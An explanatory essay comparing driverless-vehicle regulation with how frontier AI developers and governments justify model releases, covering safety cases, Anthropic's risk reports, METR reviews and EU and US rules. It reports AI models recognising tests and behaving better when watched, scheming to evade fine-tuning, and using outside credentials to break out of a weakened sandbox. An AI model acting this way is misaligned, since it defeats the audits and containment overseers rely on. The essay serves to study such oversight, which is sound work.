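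The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which writes vehicle rules for many countries, adopted its regulations for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must have audited safety management, credible testing and in-service monitoring, and must give structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). The drafts relied more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the regulations set no single performance limit. *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, describes the target as being at least as safe as a human.

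Reports differ on when the UN rules take effect. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The dates probably differ because there are two regulations under separate treaties. One lets the EU, Britain, Japan and others approve vehicles under a shared procedure. The other, which suits the United States and China, affects manufacturers only after a country writes it into its own law.

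Britain has put the "careful and competent" target into an Act of Parliament. The government must write a Statement of Safety Principles that aims for at least that level of safety and for safer roads overall. In September 2026 the statement was still a draft. It includes obeying traffic rules, responding to hazards and protecting vulnerable road users, according to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026) reports that MPs were still debating the safety rules in late November, and that the Institute of the Motor Industry wanted the rules to require proven competence from technicians who work on the vehicles.

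Companies can already apply for permits to carry passengers in Britain before the full system starts. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for that consent, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and dealings with the emergency services. A vehicle could therefore meet the national government's safety requirements and still not get permission to operate in a particular city.

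In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard yet covers how well a computer drives. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, expects to have the first one by the end of the Trump administration.

A company needs a federal exemption if its vehicle lacks the controls that existing standards require. In July 2026, NHTSA granted one to Zoox, an Amazon company whose robotaxi has no steering wheel. The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years, and NHTSA can withdraw it over "major safety issues". The agency found the vehicle as safe as one that meets the waived standards. That finding covers the vehicle's equipment more than its driving, since Morrison said the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately".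 The same month, Zoox recalled its 105 vehicles to update software that might not detect heavy smoke.

California requires two approvals for a paid robotaxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles approves where and in what conditions the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission approves the carrying of passengers. Waymo, for example, got the department's approval for a new operating area in November 2025 and then filed with the commission. The state issued its first permits to test self-driving trucks in August 2026, to Aurora and Kodiak. The Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Texas, where Aurora launched, passed a law in 2025 that requires state authorisation, but the authorisation depends largely on the developer's own statements that the vehicle meets the conditions.

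### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023, California's utilities commission allowed Cruise, owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise had reported that its cars had less than half as many collisions as human drivers over their first million driverless miles. State regulators ended the approval later that year.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible response to most collisions, but the software hadn't detected that she was under the car.

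The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 11 weeks after the commission's approval. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had at first shown them video only up to the moment the car stopped. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that its staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and had not told the officials about the dragging.

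One crash is little evidence of a fleet's average safety, and the department didn't need to dispute Cruise's statistics to suspend it. The crash revealed a fault shared by every car running the same software, so any of them might have done the same. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to fix it. A regulator that finds a software fault has to consider the whole fleet, whereas a court can respond to a human driver's terrible mistake by taking away one licence.

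The second reason may have mattered even more, because regulators depend on developers for almost all their evidence about how a driverless car behaves. If a developer leaves out the worst part of an accident, officials have grounds to doubt the rest of what it has told them, including the favourable crash statistics, and improving the software doesn't remove that doubt.

The department's rules had no numerical limit for suspension or for reinstatement. The department set no end date for Cruise's suspension and told the company what steps it would have to take to apply again. Cruise never got its California driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

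## How frontier AI developers and governments decide on release

Unlike regulators of driverless cars, who can count crashes, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have no accident statistics for the harms that worry them most, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. They have to argue that a model is safe without them, and in 2024 several researchers proposed that they do so with a safety case.

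In March of that year Joshua Clymer and three colleagues published *Safety Cases*, which sorts arguments that a model is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that people can trust the model not to cause one even though it could. The fourth kind is for models too capable for people to assess, where the developer might defer to other AI systems whose judgement has proved reliable. In November Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for the first kind of argument, applied to cyberattacks.

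The template splits its main safety claim into two subclaims. The first is that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards. The evidence for this comes from tests, such as the model scoring no higher than a "cybersecurity apprentice" on a set of tasks. The second is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer commits to watching for new kinds of attack and taking the model offline in time.

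### How AI models differ from reactors and aircraft

An aircraft maker can look up in a standard how much checking its software needs, based on how dangerous a failure would be. AI developers have no equivalent standard and must decide for themselves how much checking is enough.

Frontier AI developers also replace their products much faster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published safety assessments for three new models between 1 September and 9 November 2026. It can't write a full argument for each one, so it publishes a risk report every few months and judges each new model by how it changes the report's analysis. Waymo does something similar with its twelve criteria, but its updated software still only drives a car, while a new AI model may be able to do things that the last risk report didn't cover.

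Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also described the model's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released. A developer in that position can no longer argue that its model lacks these dangerous capabilities, so it has to rely on safeguards and on vetting its users.

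A third difference is that an AI model may recognise a test and behave better because of it, which a brake can't do. Anthropic looks for signs of this using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of its automated behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, it found evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post that reports these figures, criticises the company for giving little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

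That omission matters because an audit is informative only if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. An assessor who doubts this can't remove the doubt by running more audits.

### An attempt to calculate confidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett, Philip Fox, Joshua Krook and three colleagues, is the most thorough published attempt to calculate confidence in a frontier AI safety case. It applies Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method to an expanded fragment of the cyberattack template. The paper uses invented figures to show how the method works, so they don't measure any real model.

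The fragment is the earlier example in which a developer must detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within a week. It has seven inputs: confidence in each of three steps given the evidence, in a sideclaim for each step, and in a sideclaim that the steps follow one another without delay. The inputs range from 60 to 90 per cent. Multiplying them gives about 17 per cent confidence, a little below the earlier 21.8 per cent, which left out the last sideclaim. Adding up the doubts instead gives 150 per cent, which leaves no confidence.

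Barrett and colleagues then calculated that, to reach 95 per cent confidence in this one fragment, each of the seven inputs would need to be about 99.3 per cent. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures, and they warn that even 95 per cent might be far too low for a dangerous system.

Bloomfield and Rushby's newer formulas wouldn't help this fragment, because they also multiply the probabilities of steps in a sequence. A developer with only a 60 per cent chance of noticing an attack in time has a real problem, whatever formula it uses.

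#### Asking a panel of language models

To supply the inputs, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the others' answers, and revise. They had no human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and assigned them roles such as economist and policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points. In calculating the final figure, they gave more weight to copies whose answers stayed steady.

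They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. On these questions the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. Then they asked it how likely it was that each of eight defeaters in the template would turn out to be true:

| Defeater | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data could make the evaluation misleading | 73% |
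| Cyber risks may grow faster than monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined test scores may miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure may choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Developers can't see all the ways others enhance a model | 62% |
| The model schemes and evades fine-tuning meant to reveal its abilities | 19% |

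The defeaters aren't independent, but if they were, the chance that none of them held would be about one in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of them. Still, a developer couldn't use the template as it stood to justify a release.

When they repeated the exercise ten times, each estimate varied by only four to seven percentage points, which they count in the method's favour. This consistency makes the estimates reproducible, which helps an outside reviewer, but 50 copies of one model share that model's mistakes. Good calibration on Metaculus questions is also limited support, because those answers can be looked up later, whereas nobody will find out whether "evaluators may choose biased tasks" was 66 per cent likely. The lowest estimate in the table is especially doubtful now that newer models often recognise tests.

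#### Which doubts to investigate first

A developer with dozens of defeaters has to start somewhere. Barrett and colleagues would begin with those that challenge the logic of the argument, then those that could force the biggest changes to the system. They rank the rest with a score:

score = (probability that the defeater is true + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

A defeater's score is its probability plus its gain, divided by the effort, and each term can be weighted. In their example, one defeater is that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks, which scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The other is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure, which scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85. The team would therefore investigate detection first.

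With equal weights, the gain in confidence hardly affects the score because the probabilities are about ten times larger. The formula also raises the score for two things that can't both happen, since a team gains the confidence only if the defeater turns out to be false. The formula works best for finding fatal problems early. A team that wanted to raise confidence with the least effort would need a different ranking.

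#### Why the numbers were so hard to find

Some of the inputs are forecasts of what people will do. To estimate the chance that a developer would take its model offline within a day, an assessor has to guess whether executives would follow a very expensive emergency procedure. The steps may also depend on each other, because the same staff and budget support all of them.

A developer may still doubt whether monitoring would catch a new kind of attack. Assurance 2.0 allows the developer to accept that doubt only after assessing its risk, but nobody can estimate how likely or damaging an attack would be if they can't describe it. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, so that an undetected attack does less harm.

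Their 95 per cent confidence threshold was only an illustration, and they leave the method for choosing a real one to future research. They also propose writing the limit into the claim itself, as in "the probability of cyber misuse causing more than X billion dollars of harm is at most Z per cent", which could make a threshold easier to set. A developer might be able to justify more confidence in that claim than in a flat statement that the risk is acceptable.

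Barrett and colleagues also considered the executives who make the decision and may not understand the technical argument. They recommend one diagram with separate ratings for the evidence, the reasoning, the agreement among outside experts and the calculated confidence. An executive could see if the first three were high and the last was low, and ask why. They also say developers should define "unacceptable risk" numerically and express risks as the chance of harm, because people take a 10 per cent chance of disaster more seriously than a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. They suggest testing the diagram on its intended readers, ideally in a randomised trial.

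### What the developers' own rules require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules for releasing dangerous models. None of them requires a stated level of confidence.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, came closest to a firm condition. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version, which it describes as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, is built around risk reports and outside review of them, and separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry.

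OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but this definition doesn't specify how low the probability of such harm must be.

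Google DeepMind is the developer mentioned earlier that committed to wait for "the appropriate governance function". Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level, it reviews a safety case, which must show that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
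|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The risk of each kind of catastrophe is low | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Risks from each critical capability are manageable |
| Test of sufficiency | Verbal ratings and capability thresholds | Judgement of safeguards against capability levels | Judgement that the safety case is adequate |
| Who decides | Chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" (2025 policy) | Company leadership, advised by a safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
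| Outside review | Reviewers of risk reports, and testers before release | Where the company thinks it warranted and feasible | Where the company wants extra expertise |

OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change publicly and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This exception is partly reasonable, because withholding a model prevents less harm when attackers can use a rival's. But each company can make the same argument about the others, and the least careful developer would then influence everyone's threshold for release.

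Developers have options between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had a more powerful internal model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release.

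Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the danger, however. In its August risk report, Anthropic treated catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, as more likely to come from the company's own use of its models than from customers' use. Unlike an aircraft, which carries no passengers until the regulator approves it, an AI model may already be writing its developer's software before anybody considers releasing it.

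### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) looks much like a safety case. On misalignment, it makes eight numbered claims, several with subclaims, and lists limitations. Claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient", is the sideclaim that the list of hazards is complete. The company expresses its confidence in words.

The third claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" given either its experience with earlier models or its tests of the current ones. It considers it only "somewhat unlikely" given evidence from either deliberately flawed training or the actual training process.

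Each of the four lines of evidence is weaker than the claim they support, so the argument depends on each one adding to the others. Suppose "unlikely" means a 20 per cent chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 40 per cent. If the four lines are independent, multiplying their chances gives a 0.6 per cent chance of hidden misalignment. If they overlap completely, the chance is still 20 per cent. A model that behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested could undermine several of them at once.

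In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Developers should revise a safety case this way when they find contrary evidence, but Anthropic hasn't tied either rating to a probability, and readers can't tell how much higher the risk would have to be to stop a release.

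New evidence can also expose a missing safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in those filters and downgraded a February safety verdict. An inspector who read only the February argument could not have known that the filters were off.

### The release of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and kept its rating of misalignment risk at "low". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes some of the evidence. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged that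 Mythos 5.2 more often said it suspected it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepted the "low" rating. He also agreed that the model fell short of Anthropic's second biological threshold, which a model reaches if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. But he wanted to know what result would have crossed it. Graders estimated that experts working without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams produced with it, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a limit set in advance, a company can call each rise modest and never have to stop.

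#### A threshold of twice the speed

Mowshowitz's main objection concerned Anthropic's numerical threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. If the speed-up is large enough, models could become dangerous faster than anyone can assess them. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the work. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from more computing power.

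In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in the private version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

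In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found that the August report had understated the acceleration of AI R&D and that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of the estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

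In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling due to AI. In early November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days after METR's assessment, it released Mythos 5.2 without declaring the threshold crossed. The next day, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on evidence from current models.

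The filing and the release decision may be consistent if the filing concerns the company's future and the decision concerns a single model. But the rule covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, and it's hard to see what the company could have learned overnight.

Much of this disagreement arises because the threshold has no stated confidence level. With an estimate of about two and a range of 1.3 to 3, the chance that the true figure is above two is roughly even. If Anthropic had to act only once it was 90 per cent sure that it had crossed the line, it did not yet have to act. If it had to act unless it was 90 per cent sure that it had *not* crossed the line, it should have acted in August, when it privately reported that crossing the line was plausible. The second rule makes more sense for an early warning, because waiting for proof would delay the warning.

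A model could cross the threshold and still be safe enough to release. METR considered the July models low-risk even though it thought the threshold might already have been crossed. A better rule would have changed what Anthropic told the public, and perhaps how it prepared for its next models, but it might not have stopped the release of Mythos 5.2.

### Who checks the developers

METR's work shows both how much an outside reviewer can add and how much the reviewer depends on the company. For its assessment of acceleration, METR saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern when the subject is how to accelerate AI. METR was able to disclose that redactions had affected its conclusions, but outsiders still have to take its judgement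 largely on trust.

The terms varied between reviews. In September METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release, using ordinary access to the model, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR was not paid and approved the final text, though Anthropic could review and edit it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's internal report as evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

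Review can also improve the next argument. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February risk report, METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a kind of staff survey that often gives poorly calibrated answers. METR also said the argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before being able to automate all of it. By August, Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research.

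Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees that helps choose its board, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report. This power is most valuable when the company would rather not have the review, so it would help to know what would prompt the trust to use it.

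Other developers have also shared information with METR. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about whether anything could have made the test results misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers raised METR's confidence in those results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily, and METR had no power to stop any of them from releasing a model.

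### What governments require

The European Union has the most detailed written rule. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs must divide each serious risk into measurable tiers, decide which tiers are acceptable and explain why. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty from the limits of its own tests.

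The developer must also describe the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. These conditions determine when the release decision is reopened, which companies often leave vague. But the developer chooses the tiers and the size of the margin, much as carmakers choose their own criteria for "unreasonable risk". Two companies could therefore get the same test results from equally capable models and reach opposite decisions while both complying with the code. If the European Commission disagrees with a developer's judgement, it can restrict the model or order its withdrawal under the AI Act.

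California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is less demanding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

The US federal government has acted more forcefully with less explanation. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

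In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the arrangement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is understandable, since officials may not want to reveal what a model can do. They could still publish the level of risk they accept and the kind of evidence that would change their minds. Without either, a developer can't prepare the right evidence, and outsiders can't tell whether the government had good reasons to withdraw the models or whether it treats companies alike.

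Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to put such powers into law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and government authority to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

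David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He means that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. Anthropic could afford evaluators and compliance staff more easily than a new rival could. Congress could reduce that advantage by applying the rules only to models above a certain capability. The rules could also make people safer even if they benefited established companies.

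Senator Bernie Sanders objects that regulation of this kind wouldn't go far enough. He wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. No safety case could justify building superintelligence under such a ban. Amodei's approach would let a government allow it, so officials would need to decide how much evidence was enough.

They would still have to make that decision even with a waiting period. Evaluators would have 90 days to look for problems, but if models are improving twice as fast as before, they would have to assess about six months' worth of progress at the old rate. The law would also need to specify what happens if evaluators still have serious doubts when time runs out. If development resumed automatically, the developer would have little reason to help them finish. If it stayed on hold until they were satisfied, someone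 would have to define what evidence is enough. One clear advantage over a rule that applies only at public release is that the wait would begin while the model was still inside the company, before it could help build its successor.
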